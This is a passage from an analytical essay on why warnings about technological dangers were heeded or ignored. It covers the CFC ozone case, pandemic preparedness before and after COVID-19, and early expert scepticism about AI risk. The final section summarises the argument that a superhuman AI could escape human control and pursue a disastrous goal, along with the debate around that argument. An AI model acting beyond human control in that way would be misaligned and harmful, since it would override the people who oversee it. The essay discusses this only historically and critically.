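The Chemical Manufacturers Association argued that regulators could wait until scientists either understood the atmosphere well enough to make confident predictions or had measured a significant fall in ozone. Its paper *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), which it submitted to a United Nations committee that October, compared three statistical analyses of ozone records from ground stations. None showed a decline over the 1970s, with estimated changes of +0.8%, +1.7% and +1.0% and margins of error between 1.2 and 2 percentage points. The association argued that the stations could detect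 a trend as small as 1–2% in a decade and therefore served as an early warning system.

The measurements counted against the academy's 1979 report, which implied that 2.1% of the ozone had already gone, but they were much weaker evidence against the theory itself. The revised models, which the association quoted with approval, put the loss so far at 0.5–0.8%, which was too small to detect. Waiting for a visible decline would also have made decades of further damage unavoidable, because of the delay that Molina and Rowland had described.

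The early warning system was already failing when the association described it. In 1981, according to Andersen and colleagues, instruments at Japanese, British and other Antarctic stations recorded ozone about 20% below normal. Nobody published the readings that year or asked other stations whether theirs were also low.

### The hole that nobody predicted

The British results appeared in May 1985. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped find the decline, at first thought it might be a local peculiarity of purely scientific interest. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out that the reassuring forecasts came from models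 of a single latitude, 30° north, and that people had come to treat these results as global. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine.

Satellite data soon confirmed the loss, but it differed from the damage that Molina and Rowland had predicted. Solomon's history of the science, *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (1999), explains that researchers had expected ozone to decline by a few per cent some time in the twenty-first century, with the greatest effect about 40 kilometres up. The actual loss lay between 12 and 25 kilometres, came only in spring and was already enormous. At that height the polar sun is too weak to produce many of the free oxygen atoms needed for the cycle that Molina and Rowland proposed in 1974.

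The hole was therefore alarming, but it did not straightforwardly confirm the 1974 theory. If that theory made a hole over Antarctica no more likely than its rivals did, the discovery had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind about CFCs. Scientists had to work out what each explanation implied and then look for evidence that would distinguish them.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What it implied inside the hole |
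|---|---|---|
| Solar | A peak in solar activity had created extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone | High nitrogen oxides, with the greatest loss near the top of the stratosphere |
| Dynamical | Changed winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below | Rising air, rich in gases from the lower atmosphere |
| Chlorine | Reactions on cloud particles were releasing chlorine | Very high chlorine monoxide and low nitrogen oxides, at the height of the clouds |

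The chlorine explanation in the table was a revised version of the 1974 theory. It relied on reactions on particles, which the 1974 paper had acknowledged as a gap. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, including Rowland, proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986) that two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds, which form only in extreme cold. The reaction releases chlorine gas, which the first sunlight of spring splits into atoms. In 1987 Mario and Luisa Molina added a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms, because two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine with each other.

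A theory revised to fit an awkward fact deserves little extra credit until it passes a new test. The first such test came in 1986, when Susan Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo station in Antarctica. Her colleagues found less nitrogen dioxide than they had seen anywhere else in the world, which ruled out the solar explanation. They also found about a hundred times the usual amount of chlorine monoxide. But the group that made this measurement had to revise a surprising result for another gas, nitrous oxide, and some critics began to doubt the group's chlorine figures too. Zurer (1987), in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*, reports that by June 1987 supporters of the rival theories were shouting at each other at a NASA meeting.

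### Flying into the hole

NASA decided to send instruments into the hole. The ER-2, a modified U-2 spy plane, would fly from Punta Arenas in southern Chile, carrying one pilot and 14 experiments to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, where the ozone loss was most intense. A converted DC-8 airliner would fly lower but further, with scientists on board and instruments pointing up at the hole. Satellite maps would show the crews where the hole was each day.

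The work was dangerous because a small error at that height could stall the ER-2's only engine, and a pilot who came down in the sea would probably die within minutes. Tuck recalls in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on* (2017) that the pilot on the first flight, on 17 August 1987, turned back at 67° south because the air had reached −90°C, the temperature at which the fuel would begin to freeze. The ER-2 made 12 flights in all, and the DC-8 made 13.

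The project's staff and funders made its results harder to dismiss. Tuck, the project scientist, specialised in atmospheric motion, and before the flights he expected both winds and chemistry to contribute to the ozone loss. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made CFCs, paid part of the cost.

Every time the ER-2 crossed the edge of the hole, the same instruments measured ordinary and disturbed air in a single flight. Repeated flights also showed that chlorine monoxide rose before ozone fell. On 23 August, according to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65° but ozone stayed flat. By 16 September, ozone dropped wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, found that the disturbed region had lost about 15% of its ozone by late August and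 75% by late September, while chlorine monoxide reached 500 times its normal level.

The chlorine monoxide was there for weeks before most of the ozone disappeared, which suggests that the correlation seen on one day had no other cause, such as a wind that brought in air with little ozone and a lot of chlorine monoxide. Measurements of other gases also showed that air inside the hole was sinking, whereas the dynamical theory needed it to rise. *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (1991) compared the rate of ozone loss with the rate that the measured chlorine and bromine compounds should have produced. Together, these results are about as strong as a technical demonstration can be. The ER-2 measured the harm itself while it was happening, whereas Rowe and Martin's mouse virus had been a stand-in for the feared danger.

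### The treaty came first

These results were persuasive, but they cannot explain the Montreal Protocol. Delegates from 24 countries and the European Commission signed it on 16 September 1987, the same day that the ER-2 recorded its most striking data. The scientists presented their full findings at a conference in May 1988 and published them in 1989. Tuck remembers the findings having an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting, and early word of the high chlorine levels may well have reached the delegates. But the delegates had finished negotiating before the best evidence existed. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014) say in *The Antarctic ozone hole* that scientists were still debating the cause of the hole when governments adopted the treaty.

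Diplomats had started negotiating before anyone outside a few research stations knew about the ozone hole. In March 1985, two months before the British paper, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and provided a framework for later controls. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex.

The hole then made the talks urgent in a way that a slow decline in a computer model never had. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call it a political trigger, even if it was not yet a scientific one. It was large and frightening, and the experts had failed to foresee it. Their failure seems to have convinced people that the atmosphere could hold worse surprises, although it might have been expected to discredit the experts. Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argued that society could no longer risk experimenting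 with the atmosphere.

The protocol was a compromise. It required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century, although EPA officials had said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Governments could tighten the protocol as evidence came in, advised by standing scientific panels set up in 1988. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

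### DuPont's promise

On 30 June 1975, DuPont announced in *The New York Times* that it would stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. CSET calls this kind of public commitment tying hands, but DuPont did not say what evidence would count or who would judge it. For the next decade it lobbied against further regulation, arguing that the science was too uncertain.

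DuPont first shifted its position in September 1986. It still said publicly that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but it now supported a worldwide limit. It explained that CFC use had begun to grow again and that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to several times their current level. It also said that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if someone provided the incentives.

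A limit would still allow DuPont to keep making CFCs. In February 1988 three US senators asked the company to stop, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He repeated the 1975 promise but wrote that the evidence did not point to "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Antarctic expedition had already reported that chlorine was the main cause of the ozone hole.

Eleven days later the Ozone Trends Panel released its summary. NASA and four other organisations had set up the panel in October 1986, and more than 100 scientists took part. They reanalysed nearly all the data from ground stations and satellites rather than only reviewing published papers. After allowing for natural cycles, they found that ozone between 30° and 64° north had fallen by 1.7–3.0% between 1969 and 1986, and by 2.3–6.2% in winter. The average winter losses were larger than the models predicted.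 These latitudes include most of North America and Europe, so the problem was no longer confined to Antarctica, which has no permanent inhabitants.

The panel also rejected the most alarming claim at the time, that ozone was falling by about 1% a year worldwide. The figure came from two satellite instruments, and the panel concluded that it was an error caused by false assumptions about how a part on both instruments had degraded. Scientists trying to exaggerate the danger would have had little reason to reject that figure. The panel included Rowland and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont.

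On 24 March, less than three weeks after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

### Evidence or profit?

DuPont said science alone had driven the decision, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing partly supports this account, because the economics of CFCs cannot have changed much in 20 days, but the evidence had. The industry had also argued in its 1981 submission that regulation could wait until someone measured a significant decline in ozone. The panel had now found one, and a DuPont scientist had helped to check the finding.

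Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's 1986 decision was the important one, and that it was largely commercial. The aerosol ban had left American producers with more capacity than they could use, and CFC prices, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. No customer would pay that while CFCs were still available, so only regulation could create the market. A treaty would suit DuPont better than an American law because it would also bind European producers. Europe had declined to copy the American restrictions of the 1970s, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market after them.

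But the profits were far from certain. Just after the announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the main substitute for refrigerators was at least five years away and had not yet passed safety tests. Another promising compound had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Some expected sales never came because electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them.

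The commercial explanation also does not fit the timing well. CFCs had earned poor margins since the late 1970s, and DuPont had published a list of possible substitutes in 1980, yet it spent the next six years opposing regulation and cut its research on alternatives. European producers had the same long-term interest in a market for substitutes, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, but they were slower to accept controls. By 1986 the ozone hole had revived the threat of regulation, and DuPont's scientists had concluded that growing CFC use would cause serious ozone losses.

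Most likely, the prospect of substitutes made DuPont willing to be persuaded, and the evidence determined when it was persuaded, partly by making regulation likely. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed science, politics and economic incentives together. A company with nothing else to sell might have found the same evidence much less convincing. The 1975 promise probably mattered less than the substitutes or the evidence. It gave the senators something to quote, but it was so vague that Heckert could cite it while refusing to stop.

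### What the treaty prevented

Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, and they shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had shown how nitrogen oxides do the same. The mechanism Molina and Rowland originally proposed worked roughly where they had said it would, and by the late 1990s observations showed that about 10% of the ozone near 40 kilometres was gone. But the worst damage came decades earlier than anyone expected, from chemistry they had left out.

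Their forecast of a 15–20% global loss was never tested directly, because emissions fell, and this would usually leave room to argue that the danger had been imaginary. But much of the harm occurred before the controls took effect, so researchers could check their models against a real ozone hole and then use them to estimate what would have happened without a treaty. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which emissions of CFCs and related chemicals grow by 3% a year, a third of the rate in the early 1970s. By 2060, the October ozone layer over Antarctica is less than a sixth as thick as in the simulation with the treaty, and ozone losses are large across the entire globe.

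## Why did sound pandemic warnings not bring preparedness?

People who warned about pandemics before 2020 could cite damage from past outbreaks from the start, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs waited eleven years before anyone published a measurement of serious damage. Influenza killed as many as 50 million people in 1918. SARS, a coronavirus disease, reached 33 countries in 2002 and 2003 and killed more than 700 people before health workers brought it under control. A severe pandemic therefore had precedents, although the virus responsible might be new. The people warning about pandemics also had official standing and support from peer-reviewed experiments and government exercises, and few people in power openly disagreed with them. If disbelief were the only reason warnings fail, these warnings should have led governments to prepare.

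### Warnings of a new coronavirus

After SARS, researchers found related viruses in horseshoe bats. In *Review of Bats and SARS*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2006) warned that other bat coronaviruses could cause future outbreaks. A sceptic could reply that a bat virus might need rare changes before it could infect people.

Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina (UNC) tested that objection. *A SARS-like cluster of circulating bat coronaviruses shows potential for human emergence* (Menachery, Yount et al., 2015) reported that a bat virus could infect human cells without adapting first, and that treatments developed against SARS did not stop it. *New SARS-like virus may be nearly ready to infect humans* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2016) described the group's finding that a second bat virus had the same ability. Antibodies against SARS worked on the second virus,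 but existing SARS vaccines would not have protected people. Neither experiment showed that the viruses could spread from person to person, and the group acknowledged that an epidemic might require further adaptation.

Baric told the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health (2015) that an outbreak of such a virus was a matter of "when", not "if". The phrase was common among pandemic experts, and it is much weaker evidence than Baric's experiments. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, so a mistaken warner risks nothing by making one. It also gives a minister no reason to spend money this year rather than next.

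The most authoritative warning came in September 2019 from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up the year before. One of its two chairs, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had been prime minister of Norway and head of the WHO. The board's *A World at Risk* (2019) described a "very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. The board based the death toll on what a contagion like that of 1918 might do to a larger and much faster-travelling population. At the launch, the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the message was not new but "we have not been listening", according to WHO's *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch* (2019). The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later.

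### The bird flu experiments

Baric's 2015 paper came out while the US government was withholding funding from some research of this kind. Baric argued that limiting such research would leave the world less prepared. The restriction stemmed from an earlier dispute about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. H5N1 rarely spread between people, and some virologists doubted that it could ever do so easily.

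In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The result was strong evidence on the disputed question of whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, because nobody could have obtained it if the virus were incapable of doing so. It was weaker evidence about the danger to people, because ferrets are only a stand-in for humans and the experiments didn't show how likely the change was to happen in nature.

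Many experts thought the demonstration had created a new hazard, because the viruses might escape from a laboratory and a detailed paper might help someone make them deliberately. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. But most sceptics would have had to take the result of a redacted paper on trust, and researchers who wanted to watch for similar changes in wild viruses would not have had the details.

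In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which eventually lasted about a year. It resembled the 1974 moratorium, but Paul Berg's committee had asked colleagues to stop before anyone did the most worrying experiments. The influenza researchers paused after the two groups had submitted their results to journals, too late to prevent the hazard that had caused the alarm.

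A WHO meeting in February, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

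The two groups had hoped to show that governments should take H5N1 more seriously as a pandemic threat. Instead, much of the argument was about whether governments should take laboratories more seriously as a threat. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it did not lift the suspension until December 2017. (MERS is another coronavirus disease.)

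### Crimson Contagion

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. The last one ran from 13 to 16 August and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists catch a new influenza virus in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after that case in the scenario, when 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths were forecast in the United States.

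The participants' actions in the exercise were real evidence about the government, but the death toll was scripted and so was no evidence of how likely or how deadly a pandemic would be. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments and no money to reimburse them. States did not know how to request supplies. American factories could not make enough vaccines, N95 masks, needles or syringes, and imports would not make up the shortfall because every other country would want the same goods.

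HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a pandemic virus was identified. Any delay in funding would delay vaccines and let other buyers take the available supplies. When COVID-19 came, Congress passed its first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, more than six weeks after the first confirmed American case.

According to HuffPost, the New York Times reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. That criticism is fair for the rules on who could task and pay whom, which officials could have started to fix at once. It is less fair for manufacturing, since nobody could have built a mask industry in the few months between August and the outbreak. But officials had been running pandemic exercises and reviews for years. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board reviewed the recommendations that expert panels made after the 2009 influenza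 pandemic and the 2014–2016 West African Ebola epidemic, and found that governments had implemented many of them poorly or not at all.

### What governments had paid for

The board reported that most countries could reach an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person per year. By July 2019, 59 countries had written national plans for health emergencies, but none had fully funded theirs. Only a third of countries had the capacities to detect and report outbreaks that the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty, require. The WHO's fund for the first days of an emergency was empty after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The World Bank had created a facility to pay out early in an epidemic, but had set conditions for payment so strict that it did not work.

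Governments had heeded the warnings to some extent. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which several governments and foundations started in 2017 to develop vaccines, had raised $750 million by June 2019. The WHO had secured access to more than 400 million doses of vaccine for an influenza pandemic, and the world's factories could make an estimated 6.4 billion doses.

Most of this protection was against influenza. The board found very little progress on drugs and vaccines for other respiratory diseases, although SARS had been one and Baric had warned of more. Even against influenza, stockpiling depended on guessing the right strain. In Crimson Contagion, the government's vaccines were for the right type of influenza but did not match the scenario's virus and could serve only as a first dose. Masks work against any respiratory virus, but the US had given out most of the N95s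 in its national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic and never fully replaced them.

### The country that ranked first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and the main finding was that no country was prepared for epidemics (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics*, 2019). But the index also ranked the countries, and the United States came first with 83.5.

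Early in the pandemic, President Trump mentioned the ranking at a White House briefing, saying "We're rated No. 1," according to Crosswalk's *U.S. Is Best-Prepared Country to Handle a Pandemic, 2019 Study Finds* (2020). The index was meant to warn governments, but its ranking had given the U.S. government a reason to feel safe. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* was a later attempt to correct this reading, and it repeated that every country had important gaps.

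More than a million Americans died of COVID-19, and researchers soon asked whether the scores meant anything. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven of the 12 linked higher scores to higher mortality, three linked them to lower mortality, and three found no significant association. (One study counts twice because its result reversed after 2021.)

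Much of the apparent link between preparedness and higher death rates comes from differences in testing. Countries with low preparedness scores tend to test less, so they report fewer cases and deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for this. Reported cases were unrelated to the index, but each 10% increase in a country's score was associated with 13.5% fewer estimated infections in the first 100 days and 9.1% fewer in the first 300. The link with death rates also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between scores and death rates was +0.52 early in the pandemic and had vanished by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have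 lower death rates.

Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, also adjusted for differences in age between populations, and found that greater preparedness was associated with lower mortality. Nuzzo helped create the index, so a sceptic may want independent confirmation. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, provide only part of it. Across 59 countries, they found that higher scores were associated with fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number predicted from earlier trends) in 2020 and 2021. The association weakened when they compared advanced economies only with each other and emerging economies only with each other, so the index may mostly separate rich countries from poor ones.

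Even on the most favourable reading, the United States did far worse than its score implied. Nuzzo and Ledesma call it a clear outlier among highly prepared countries. The index measured what a country had, such as laboratories and plans, but could not measure whether its leaders would use them well. Prasiska and colleagues point to the conflicting guidance Americans received from Trump and public health experts. Most governments that accepted the warnings did not build enough capacity, and at least one that had built a good deal of it used it poorly.

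### Why belief did not become action

Suppose a finance minister fully accepts that a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any given year. The minister then has about a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term with no pandemic to justify spending on preparedness. If new evidence doubled the estimate to 2% a year, the chance of finishing the term without a pandemic would still be about 92%. More credible warnings would therefore have changed the minister's beliefs without much changing the incentives.

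The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board cited an estimate that spending $1.9–3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would bring the world more than $30 billion a year in benefits. But governments have to fund this from the current year's budget, and the public doesn't hear about the outbreaks it prevents. This seems to affect how people vote. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with federal spending on natural disasters, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

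Many of the benefits of preparedness also go to other countries. A laboratory that catches an outbreak early protects people everywhere, so each government has a reason to let others pay for it. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build the capacities that the health regulations require, but its members did not monitor whether they kept the promise. Breaking it therefore had no consequences for them, and making it was little evidence that they would act.

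The board also described "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. Mild outbreaks make the neglect worse. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed fewer people than officials had feared, and critics accused them of overreacting. Officials had faced the same criticism in 1976, when the United States vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

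The earlier warnings about technology were easier to act on. Berg's colleagues only had to postpone some experiments, and a treaty on CFCs could work because a few companies made most of them and expected to find substitutes. Pandemic preparedness has no comparable endpoint, so nearly 200 governments have to renew its budget every year, including years without a pandemic.

Some countries did act, usually after a disaster of their own. South Korea had a serious MERS outbreak in 2015. In 2018 it contained a second potential outbreak, which the board credited to political will, investment and a better health system. It also did comparatively well against COVID-19. South Korean officials had no better evidence about future pandemics than American officials did, but they had recently had to answer for a failure, which probably made the consequences of another seem more serious to them.

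### Did COVID-19 persuade governments?

If experience at home persuaded South Korea to prepare, COVID-19 should have persuaded every country. It did bring funding during the emergency, and companies had vaccines ready within a year. In 2024 governments amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states make decisions, adopted a Pandemic Agreement that WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. The United States took no part in the final talks because in January Trump had ordered it to leave both the negotiations and the WHO.

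The governments adopted the agreement without settling its hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries where an outbreak starts want a guarantee that they will get some of the vaccine if they hand over the virus. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had described this problem in September 2019, when the only such arrangement covered pandemic influenza. No such arrangement covered COVID-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses.

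Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. In September they were still negotiating over what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). A few delegations felt that the stakes were too high to rush. That same month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects feared delay could put the whole process at risk. Both views are reasonable, but the concern about delay fits better with what happened after SARS, the 2009 pandemic and Ebola.

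Tovar da Silva Nunes, a Brazilian ambassador, reported considerable progress in the November talks on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, more than seven years after the pandemic began. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

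## Why did most experts discount the early warnings about AI?

Pandemic experts could point to past outbreaks, laboratory results and official reviews, and governments mostly believed them. The people who warned about advanced AI before about 2022 had much less to point to. Most of them worked outside AI research, the machines they feared did not exist, and many AI researchers associated the subject with science fiction.

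### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The central argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

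Good had excellent credentials. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies extinction risks, describes Good as a Cambridge-trained mathematician who broke codes at Bletchley Park and was a friend of Alan Turing. Good also gave a date, judging it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that scores predictions about superintelligence, marks this one as wrong. The missed date doesn't refute Good's argument, which is about what such a machine would do, not when it would arrive. But the date was the only part of the case that anyone could check, and there was no experimental evidence to offset the failed prediction.

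From 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned Good's idea into an organised warning. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, says the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute reasoned that people would be unable to stop a vastly superhuman AI from pursuing its goal, and that a goal chosen without great care would probably be disastrous, because the things people value are a tiny subset of the possible goals. It concluded that somebody had to work out how to specify a safe, or "Friendly", goal before anyone built such an AI.

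The institute's staff were plainly committed. In 2011 it spent about $500,000 a year and paid full-time staff between $36,000 and $80,000, and some of its fellows worked only for room and board. It also had rich supporters. The technology investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 in the past year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its arguments, and became a donor when he found nobody. But the institute had no working system, its few publications were mostly in philosophy, and hardly any prominent AI researchers endorsed it.

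### The field's first reply

AI researchers gave an organised response to the warnings in 2009, through a panel on the long-term future of AI set up by Eric Horvitz, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including leading figures such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. One group of panellists suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

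That group also wanted scientists to share the reasons for their "overall comfort", but the interim report does not give any. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. An outsider who read it learned that eminent people were not worried, but offering that reassurance required as little sacrifice as issuing the warnings.

The panel knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI to make malicious software that studied its victims, but it still recommended research on defences before any evidence of such attacks appeared. Lack of precedent was therefore not its main objection. Malicious software and learning algorithms both existed, and the panel could easily imagine someone combining them, but nobody could trace a similar path from the software of 2009 to a machine that escaped human control.

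About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck researchers as too alarmist. By then, a good fraction of those researchers had changed their view of how near human-level AI was, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than 50 years of research. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, had made this possible. People who had missed a breakthrough only a few years away had little basis for dismissing a larger one in later decades. However, faster progress showed only that powerful AI might come sooner, not that people would lose control of it.

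### What a sympathetic sceptic asked for

Karnofsky (2011), then a head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Singularity Institute to decide what to tell its donors. He already accepted that a badly designed superhuman AI could threaten human existence, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. He looked for patents, publications and commercial products. He said the mission did not require any of these, but people with rare insight ought to be able to do something others had tried and failed to do. In Spence's terms, he was asking for a signal that would be far harder to produce for a group without insight than for a group with it.

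The institute replied that it was trying to publish more, but that releasing knowledge useful for building general AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as translation software, and the two sides agreed to disagree. If the institute's theory was right, the achievements most likely to impress a sceptic would also have brought the danger closer. Virologists faced a similar problem in the same year and chose to go ahead with a demonstration, making H5N1 spread between ferrets.

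In 2012 Karnofsky published a much fuller case against the institute, with three main objections:

- Even if 100 highly qualified people had checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, he thought the chance of disaster on switching it on was over 90%. The proof might contain an error, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.
- The institute assumed that a powerful AI would be an "agent" that acts to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could instead be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user.
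- The scenario depended on a sudden jump to superhuman AI. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky's first objection resembles the argument of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg that a calculation is only as reliable as the theory behind it. He applied that reasoning to the proposed remedy, so the objection made AI look more dangerous. Of his objections, the tool argument most directly challenged the claim that AI was dangerous.

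He also criticised the organisation for its lack of impressive endorsements, its reluctance to set measurable tests for itself, and a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He praised the staff's "sincere wish to do whatever they can to help the world", but recommended that donors withhold their money. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

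### *Superintelligence* and the silence of experts

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more carefully stated. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's was a real problem. Bostrom had an academic post and a university publisher, which Yudkowsky lacked. But he was not a machine learning researcher either, and the argument still had no experimental support.

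In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky explained how the reception of the book *Superintelligence* changed his view. He had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that their silence meant they knew of strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to write down. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends in AI told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have specific objections. The published criticisms of the book did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015, which led to an open letter, confirmed his new view. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

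How much a sceptic should infer from experts' silence depends on how often experts ignore correct warnings. Suppose the sceptic gives a warning a 5% chance of being right, and experts ignore 90% of wrong warnings. If they ignore only 20% of correct ones, their silence should lower the estimate to about 1%. If the subject falls outside everyone's field and they ignore 80% of correct ones, it should fall only to about 4.5%. Karnofsky had been reasoning as in the first case, but the second was closer to the truth.

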